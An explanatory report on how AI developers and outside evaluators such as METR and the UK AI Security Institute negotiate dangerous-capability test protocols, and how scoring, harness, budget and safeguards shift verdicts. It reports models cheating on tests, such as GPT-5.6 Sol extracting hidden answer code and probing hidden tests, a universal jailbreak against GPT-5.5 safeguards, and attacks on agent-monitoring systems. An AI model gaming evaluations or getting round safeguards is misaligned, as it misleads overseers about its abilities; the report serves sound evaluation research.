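# Negotiated test protocols: what happens when AI developers help set the conditions of their own safety tests

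## What is a test protocol, and why would a developer help write one?

Developers of the most capable AI models usually test them before release for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers run many of them themselves and invite outside evaluators, from government institutes or independent research groups, to run others. Each test follows a protocol, a plan that sets out what the evaluator will test and under which conditions, how it will score the results, and which results will lead to which actions. A negotiated protocol is one that the developer helped write.

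Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks and has asked an outside evaluator to test whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. The two have a lot to agree on before testing starts. The developer has one version of the model trained to refuse to attack computer systems and another, without that training, that refuses nothing. It also has software that makes the model better at hacking, but would rather not share it. The evaluator has forty practice networks and enough money to let the model attack each of them for an hour, or a few of them for a week. Someone has to decide how many break-ins would be too many. And the developer is still training the model, so the version the evaluator receives on Monday may not be the version the developer releases.

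Three weeks for testing is generous by recent standards. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, had about that long with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, though OpenAI reported 15 days. The blogger miclchen gathered these figures with an AI model's help and then spot-checked them for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. On the same list, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the experiments to take a long time to develop. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

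### The parts of a protocol

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". That covers which test items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs. A test that informs a release decision needs more than this, because somebody also has to judge what the score means and decide what to do about it.

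The verdict depends on a threshold, the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or delays a release. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models, reports that OpenAI treated all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and built safeguards to match. None reached High in AI self-improvement.

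How close a model comes to a threshold depends partly on the model and partly on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to draw out the model's best performance. A model that fails a task when given only a bare question may succeed with clearer instructions, more time to reason, or extra training on similar problems. Much of the effort goes into the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model works on a task. The budget is how much text, time or money the model may use, or how many attempts it gets. An evaluator who tunes prompts on the same tasks it later scores will overstate what the model can do, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests holding back 20 to 30 per cent of the tasks for the final run.

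Breaking into a practice network shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model could not do it with the harness, budget and effort used in that test. To claim that a model lacks a capability, known as a rule-out claim, evaluators must also argue that nobody with more skill or money would have got much further. They cannot always make that argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

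The table lists the parts of a protocol in a sensible order for the parties to settle them. Most of the examples come from METR's November 2025 test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. Two concern GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, which METR (2026) tested the following June.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | What the test should show or rule out | Six more months of development on the current trend are unlikely to produce a model that makes AI researchers ten times faster, or one that can keep itself running beyond human control |
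| Model version | Which saved copy the evaluator gets | The copy that OpenAI supplied on 7 November and named as final four days later |
| Safeguards | Whether refusals and filters are on or off | GPT-5.6 Sol: OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one |
| Harness | What software the model works through | METR's own, with OpenAI's Codex software as a cross-check |
| Budget | How much the model may use | 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt |
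| Tasks | What the model has to do | 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and how to add it up | The length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time; 14 runs in which it cheated counted as failures |
| Threshold | What score counts as dangerous | METR judged that a projected score below 20 hours would still fall short |
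| Action | What follows if the model reaches the threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol: High in cybersecurity, so extra safeguards |
| Publication | Who may publish what, and who checks it first | OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed and approved METR's report |

METR supplied the tasks, the harness and the scoring rule. OpenAI decided which copies of the model METR would see and when, and what action to take, if any. METR warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

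### Why the developer wants a low score

A developer wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark, such as a test of mathematics or programming, so it has every reason to build the best harness it can, pay for long reasoning and advertise the result. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a low score is better commercially. A score above the threshold means the developer has to build safeguards, perhaps delay the release, and report an unwelcome result in its safety document.

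Low scores are also much easier to produce than high ones. A weak harness, a small budget or a version of the model that declines the tasks will each lower a hacking score without anyone falsifying a number, whereas a top score on a hard mathematics test takes effort. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point to developers who report only results with safeguards switched on. The model then looks less dangerous than it will be if someone finds a way round those safeguards after release. Customers soon notice an inflated mathematics score, but attackers may be the first to notice that a developer has underrated a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

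Companies usually "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

But developers also have reasons to want accurate tests. A developer that underestimates its model risks releasing something dangerous under its own name, and Charnock and colleagues argue that companies make better release decisions when they understand what their models can do. Evaluators also sometimes overestimate a model's abilities, so a developer that disputes a high score may be right, even though it has an obvious motive to dispute it.

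### Why involve the developer at all

The simplest reason is access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since 2023, twelve of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), without the companies' involvement. METR does this kind of independent evaluation on models that are already public. To test a model before release, an evaluator needs the developer to provide it, which means the two are already negotiating.

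Developers also know things about their models that outsiders would take weeks to learn. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its first year, asks for regular technical discussions with the people who have the most experience testing the model. The institute wants to hear about elicitation techniques, planned safeguards and the developer's findings, which it can use to calibrate its own results. It also acknowledges that it is a long way from eliciting everything a well-motivated attacker could.

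This kind of help matters most for a rule-out claim. When METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of the kinds it had examined, it relied partly on OpenAI's statements that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR had no independent check on these statements and assumed they were true. It probably could not have done without them, because an outsider cannot search for a tool it has never heard of.

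The developer's advice is not always the best available. METR tried OpenAI's Codex harness on the same model and got an estimated score of under an hour, compared with about two hours and 40 minutes using METR's own harness. The two runs used somewhat different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, and METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for other kinds of work. Still, an evaluator who had assumed the developer's harness was the best choice would have reported a much lower score.

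Some tests are beyond most outsiders. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could train it up to High capability in biology or cyberattacks. Finding out meant attempting that training at scale, which few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure or expertise to do, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). So OpenAI ran the experiment itself and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final training procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. This is a respectable arrangement, but a review of methods cannot catch errors that emerge only when somebody runs the test, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose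 members are developers, acknowledges.

Another reason is secrecy, some of it commercial. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each next word may be able to work out its size and design, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Secrecy also matters for security, because the version of a model that outside evaluators most need, one that refuses nothing, is also the version a criminal would most like to steal. METR (2026) sorts its confidential information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing and on what timetable, and they use code names. Evaluators have secrets too. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and it does not want to reveal its full methods to them.

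Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements can probably contain the risk. If they are right, secrecy is a good reason to give a developer a say in how an evaluator accesses the model and which details the evaluator publishes. It is a much weaker reason to let the developer help choose the tasks or decide what score counts as dangerous.

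Finally, the developer can save the evaluator time. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones, build a custom harness or repeat failed tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for the Codex harness, which can save an evaluator days of trial and error. But the developer sets the release date, so it is largely responsible for the shortage of time that makes its help so valuable. A longer testing window can delay the release, though, and a developer that keeps training for another month may end up selling a different model from the one the evaluator tested.

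### Three kinds of influence

A developer can influence a test by choosing the conditions beforehand, changing them midway, or selecting what the public hears afterwards. All the reasons above for involving developers apply to the first. Some also apply to the other two, but less convincingly.

Changing test conditions midway can be proper. METR published a dated log of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early copy on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second copy was the final one, and the next day that a bug might have affected that copy and it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR did so, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Without the warning, it might have published results distorted by the bug.

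A developer that has just seen a score above its threshold might give the same warning, and the bug might be just as real. An outsider could tell the two cases apart only from a record of when each side learned of the scores and when the developer found the bug.

Selective reporting is even harder to detect, because it leaves the test itself unchanged. A developer can run an evaluation with and without safeguards, then publish only the result with safeguards. It can also ask an evaluator to remove a passage as confidential, or hold a contractual right to approve the whole report. METR writes that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report did not change the report's conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions based on non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside four developers, states that nothing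 the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they at least know that someone outside the companies saw the redacted passages.

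## What do AI developers and outside evaluators agree before a test today?

Outside evaluators normally sign an agreement before a developer gives them an unreleased model, and few of these agreements are public. OpenAI's contracts make their own terms confidential, but in November 2025 the company published excerpts to show what evaluators sign. Much of the other detail comes from METR, which opens many of its reports with a note on the kind of agreement it signed and how much control the developer had over the report's text. The public record is therefore most complete for one evaluator, METR, and two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and other evaluators may have better or worse terms.

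The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The standard is voluntary, so developers and evaluators still negotiate terms.

### Access and time

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. The lowest lets evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, but gives them little other information about it. The middle level adds a partial view of the model's workings and substantial information about it. The highest lets evaluators examine the model's internals and requires the developer to give them comprehensive information.

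By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models it intends to release, and it provides more when it thinks a safety question requires it. For GPT-5, in August 2025, it supplied early copies of the model and some of its own test results, and where necessary it agreed not to retain evaluators' data. Groups testing for cyberattack and biological risks got the model both with and without safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. This text sometimes shows whether a model gave a wrong answer deliberately, which an evaluator cannot tell from the answer alone.

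Anthropic gave METR ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 before releasing it in September 2026. That is half the time that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. METR used the time to run five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to speed up the training of a small language model (METR, 2026).

METR (2026) also had ten business days with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, but used its own tests only to supplement information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI's contribution to Anthropic's research. METR could hardly have run 212 benchmarks itself in ten days, so relying on Anthropic's information was probably a good use of the time. But its conclusions depended on how well Anthropic had elicited the model's abilities and whether Anthropic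 had run the right tests.

Short deadlines also affect how current a published result is. When METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared on 9 November 2026, its observations were almost seven weeks old. They concerned a copy of the model that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". By then METR (2026) had finished a much deeper study of Anthropic, and it referred readers to that study for its broader view.

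Evaluators can make their tests independent of release dates by assessing a company instead of a model. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR designed the exercise so that it could repeat it periodically, whatever the companies were releasing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving.

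METR's deeper study of Anthropic ran for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists what the team saw: performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and about 15 interviews. METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

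In mid-October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators see material the company cannot publish, then give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

Evaluators working inside a company can test things they could not reach through an outside connection to a model. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

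### Scope and test conditions

OpenAI uses outsiders in three ways. Some run independent evaluations with their own methods. Some review OpenAI's methods without running the tests. Others are subject experts who try the model on problems from their own field and fill in a survey. For example, OpenAI gave biologists and other specialists a version of GPT-5 that refuses nothing and asked them to work through biological scenarios they devised themselves. The specialists then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice.

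These jobs support different conclusions, and even an independent evaluation may not address the developer's threshold. METR examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, and whether Claude Opus 5.5 would do so. It stated that it did not intend the work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this determination. Both statements can be true, but a hurried reader of the system card might think that an outsider had checked the threshold.

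Developers also have views on how evaluators should run their tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, says the company now sends evaluators guidance on getting the best performance out of its models. The company also asks anyone testing capabilities to use Codex as a "common floor", which means running at least one baseline through the tool that customers are likely to use.

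This is a reasonable request, because a bare connection to a model can hide abilities that any paying customer would find. A floor also leaves evaluators free to use something better, as they sometimes should, since METR's own harness had outperformed Codex on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But an evaluator with two weeks and a small staff may never use anything better than the minimum, in which case OpenAI will have set the conditions of the whole test through its product.

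Some of OpenAI's advice works against a developer's interest in a low score. If a model is still improving at the largest budget tested, OpenAI recommends reporting the result as a lower bound. It also recommends that reports state the claim and version being tested, the safeguards, the harness and the budget, subject to security and confidentiality, but it does not list the score that would trigger extra safeguards.

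### The review of gpt-oss

The most detailed public account of a negotiated scope concerns OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI tried to train it to High capability, as a malicious user might. METR was one of the outside groups that reviewed the methods.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a reviewer's recommendation was in scope if it concerned better elicitation or additional evaluations, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was something OpenAI could do within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version also allowed recommendations about safeguards. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also did not ask what might happen if someone with more resources than the attacker it had imagined, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model and published the result.

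OpenAI sent the reviewers a draft of its paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

Several were about ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA out of four biology tests. METR therefore thought a model's ProtocolQA score might matter a great deal to whether OpenAI classed that model as High.

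In response, OpenAI added training data closer to ProtocolQA, using biology protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. It fixed faults that had made the test overestimate performance, and reran all the models. It also published data on how often the models refused, so that readers could separate refusals from failures, and a graph of how scores on one test changed as the model got more computation.

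In its model card, the safety document it published with gpt-oss, OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted. METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional evaluations, one of three requests for information, and none on safeguards. METR does not explain the difference, but it regards one further recommendation as partly addressed, which would bring the total to nine.

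In that urgent recommendation about thresholds, METR had asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High, with a justification. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers evaluation results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

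Pre-registration is valuable because outsiders can compare the result with a plan that nobody could quietly alter. With a private register, OpenAI's staff can still hold themselves to a plan, but METR had no way to check whether they did. It is also unclear how much the thresholds affect OpenAI's classification of a model. Under its safety framework, OpenAI treats test results as indications to weigh alongside other evidence, so a model could presumably exceed a registered threshold without OpenAI classing it as High.

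The non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its account of the review for approval. OpenAI asked for one material edit, to a passage that mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft, because it considers its drafts confidential. METR removed the passage and says its conclusions did not change. But the passage was part of METR's discussion of the threshold criteria, the one urgent matter still unresolved, and readers cannot find out what the draft said about those criteria.

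### Payment

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credit for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. That covers the current test, but an evaluator could still wonder whether an unwelcome result will lose it the next contract.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is unpaid, and METR says it accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessments. It does accept free model access and tokens (the units companies use to charge for model use) from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR describes the free tokens as significant and uses them for general research as well as evaluations.

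METR is funded mostly by donations, and it refuses any made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Anthropic raises some of the same concerns when it says that an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence will be the hardest of these conditions to meet for an evaluator whose business is testing unreleased models.

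### Confidentiality

OpenAI's published contract excerpts define confidential information to include unreleased models, everything those models produce, and any work an evaluator creates by using them. A table of test scores on an unreleased model is therefore OpenAI's confidential information, even if the evaluator wrote every question.

Confidentiality does not necessarily end when a model launches. The contract's restriction depends on whether the model is public on the date the evaluator wants to publish, and each version and snapshot counts separately. An early copy, or one without safeguards, may never become public. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities often prefer to test those versions, so some of their most informative results may stay confidential after customers are using the finished model.

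Another, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the publicly available version and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and the differences in their wording suggest that not every evaluator signs the same contract.

METR also sets its own restrictions, telling staff to comment on AI developers only on the basis of public information. They may say, for example, that a company's safety policy lacks a particular component. Outside official communications, they should not say that no developer has anything close to a certain capability, because that could reveal something METR learned through private access. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model counts as a possible slip.

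Developers have good reason to care about security. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither group got any sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

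### The right to publish

OpenAI's contract lets evaluators use their work for research and academic publication if they submit it first and OpenAI approves it in writing. The company says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. For its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had a narrower, informal understanding that OpenAI would look for confidential material and would not be approving conclusions about safety. The difference could matter because an evaluator and a developer who disagree about whether a test drew out a model's full abilities may each think the other has a fact wrong.

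In practice, the cuts that METR describes have been modest. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that the material removed from its report on GPT-5 included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions or tone.

METR has worked under several different arrangements since 2025:

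| Work | Developer's power over the text | What METR told readers about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR on gpt-oss, October 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | OpenAI asked for one material edit, which METR describes |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No right of approval, but companies could redact or anonymise their own non-public information | METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
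| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it | OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off the final text |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether its findings depended on it |

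The Frontier Risk Report gave METR the most control over its own text. The four companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. But until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without anyone announcing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part at first and left because it disliked where the assessment was heading.

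METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected the work. This was part of why it offered the silent exit, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which seems right as long as the tests are voluntary.

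In its arrangement with Anthropic that autumn, METR gained the right to tell readers when a redaction mattered, which is part of its published approach to transparency. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

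Readers of that assessment can therefore see roughly where material was redacted, but they cannot redo the reasoning. Lorica reports that METR's central estimate is a doubling of the pace at which Anthropic's models improve on well-defined tasks, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Given this uncertainty, it would help if a second evaluator could look at the same material.

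Anthropic's right to redact has not kept METR from publishing criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that the danger from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR came closer to agreeing with the next edition, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

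That is about as direct a disagreement as an evaluator can have with a developer, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it. But it concerned the state of Anthropic's models on 15 July, and METR published it on 5 November, too late for anyone to use it in deciding what to do in July.

### Government institutes

Governments also have agreements with developers, but they have said less about the terms. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give its AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after their public release. The announcement did not say who would choose the tests, or whether the companies could review the results before publication.

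Developers and outside evaluators can divide the work of a test between them. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that the model was supposed to refuse, and the institute devised the attack. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards that worked on every request OpenAI had provided, and used Codex to build a custom harness that applied it automatically. Although OpenAI chose the requests, the institute could still expose this weakness because it was free to decide how hard to attack the safeguards.

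## Which choices in a protocol can change the verdict?

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard software tasks. The model could complete tasks that take a human expert about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The model, harness, budget and tasks were the same for all three results.

These figures are time horizons, the measure METR had also used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. A time horizon reflects how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock, runs the model six times on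 each task, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

### How to score a cheat

METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with ReAct, a simple harness in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

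| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a problem. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval stretched to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

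METR treats none of the three as a robust measurement. The result depends on how many cheats METR caught and how it scored them, and the wording of prompts and tasks may affect how often a model cheats. METR also considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

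If the threshold had been fixed, the choice of scoring rule would have determined the verdict. Under the 20-hour threshold that METR had applied to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol passes if cheating is scored as failure, but fails under either of the other two rules.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its first-pass horizon was roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating, and the corrected estimate was about 6 hours. OpenAI cites this as an example of why evaluators should review runs by hand. It is right, although a developer that asks for strict treatment of cheating is requesting a change that lowers its own model's score.

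Even the choice of curve fitted to the results can change a model's estimated time horizon. METR (2026) altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The real failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the estimate for long tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the horizon by up to 35 per cent.

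### Which copy of the model, and whether it refuses

Two copies of a model can share a name but differ in ability. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a copy of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which it ran on its two cyber ranges. These are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer copy completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

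Safeguards usually lower the score, because a model that refuses a task gets the same zero as a model that can't do it. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with crimes under US law, the small model Gemma-2B refused between 63 and 92 per cent of requests, depending on the method of attack. When an attack got past the model's safeguards, its answers were about as specific as those of larger models, so its low score was mostly due to refusals rather than a lack of ability.

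METR's 2024 example guidelines for elicitation classify ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, since a little extra training would probably remove them. The evaluator can fix the refusal and run the task again, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. The last option takes little work but can overstate the model's ability, because the model may have refused a task it could not have done anyway.

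The guidelines also contain a good check for gaming. Evaluators may exclude or repeat runs because of spurious failures, but METR says they should not use this discretion to lower the total score. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the score significantly, METR regards that as evidence of gaming. Spurious successes need a separate rule because removing them can legitimately lower the score. Removing GPT-5.4's cheats, for example, more than halved its time horizon.

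Testing with safeguards on is still the right choice if the question is what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

### The harness

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on five models, using general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst harness. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; if they are counted as wrong, the gap is 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap was only 4 to 6 points across the two levels of difficulty. Starace had preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but among the Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from elaborate harnesses on the harder tasks. The simplest harness also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap.

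Other comparisons differ on how much the harness matters, even for the same model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on a software engineering test with a standard harness and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. But when METR (2026) measured the same model's time horizon with Claude Code and with ReAct, it found no significant difference. Claude Code did better in about half (50.7 per cent) of METR's statistical resamples.

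As with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR suspects that the developers' tools are better suited to other kinds of work, because people mostly use them interactively and check in as they go. When GPT-5 ran in Codex, it sometimes finished by offering further help, even though there was no user.

How much the choice of harness affects model rankings seems to depend heavily on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings matched across harnesses, with 1 as perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another that involves using websites, though both estimates are quite uncertain.

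Harnesses can also differ greatly in how many tokens they use, even when their scores hardly differ. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found gaps of no more than 8 percentage points in success rates, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens used per solved task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, but the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. If an evaluator sets a tight token limit, a model could score lower in a harness that uses more tokens.

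How the harness handles memory matters more in long tasks. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important details of earlier work as a run gets longer. OpenAI concludes that testing some models without compaction would understate what they can do.

### The budget

On AISI's cyber ranges, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and OpenAI notes that performance was still rising at 100 million.

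A small budget hurts most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on less than 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. (AISI uses the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual one.)

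An attacker could easily afford these budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Evaluators have to spend much more than attackers because they run many tasks many times.

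Outside cybersecurity the picture is more mixed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June study from AISI, raised budgets well beyond their usual levels on several public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
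| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

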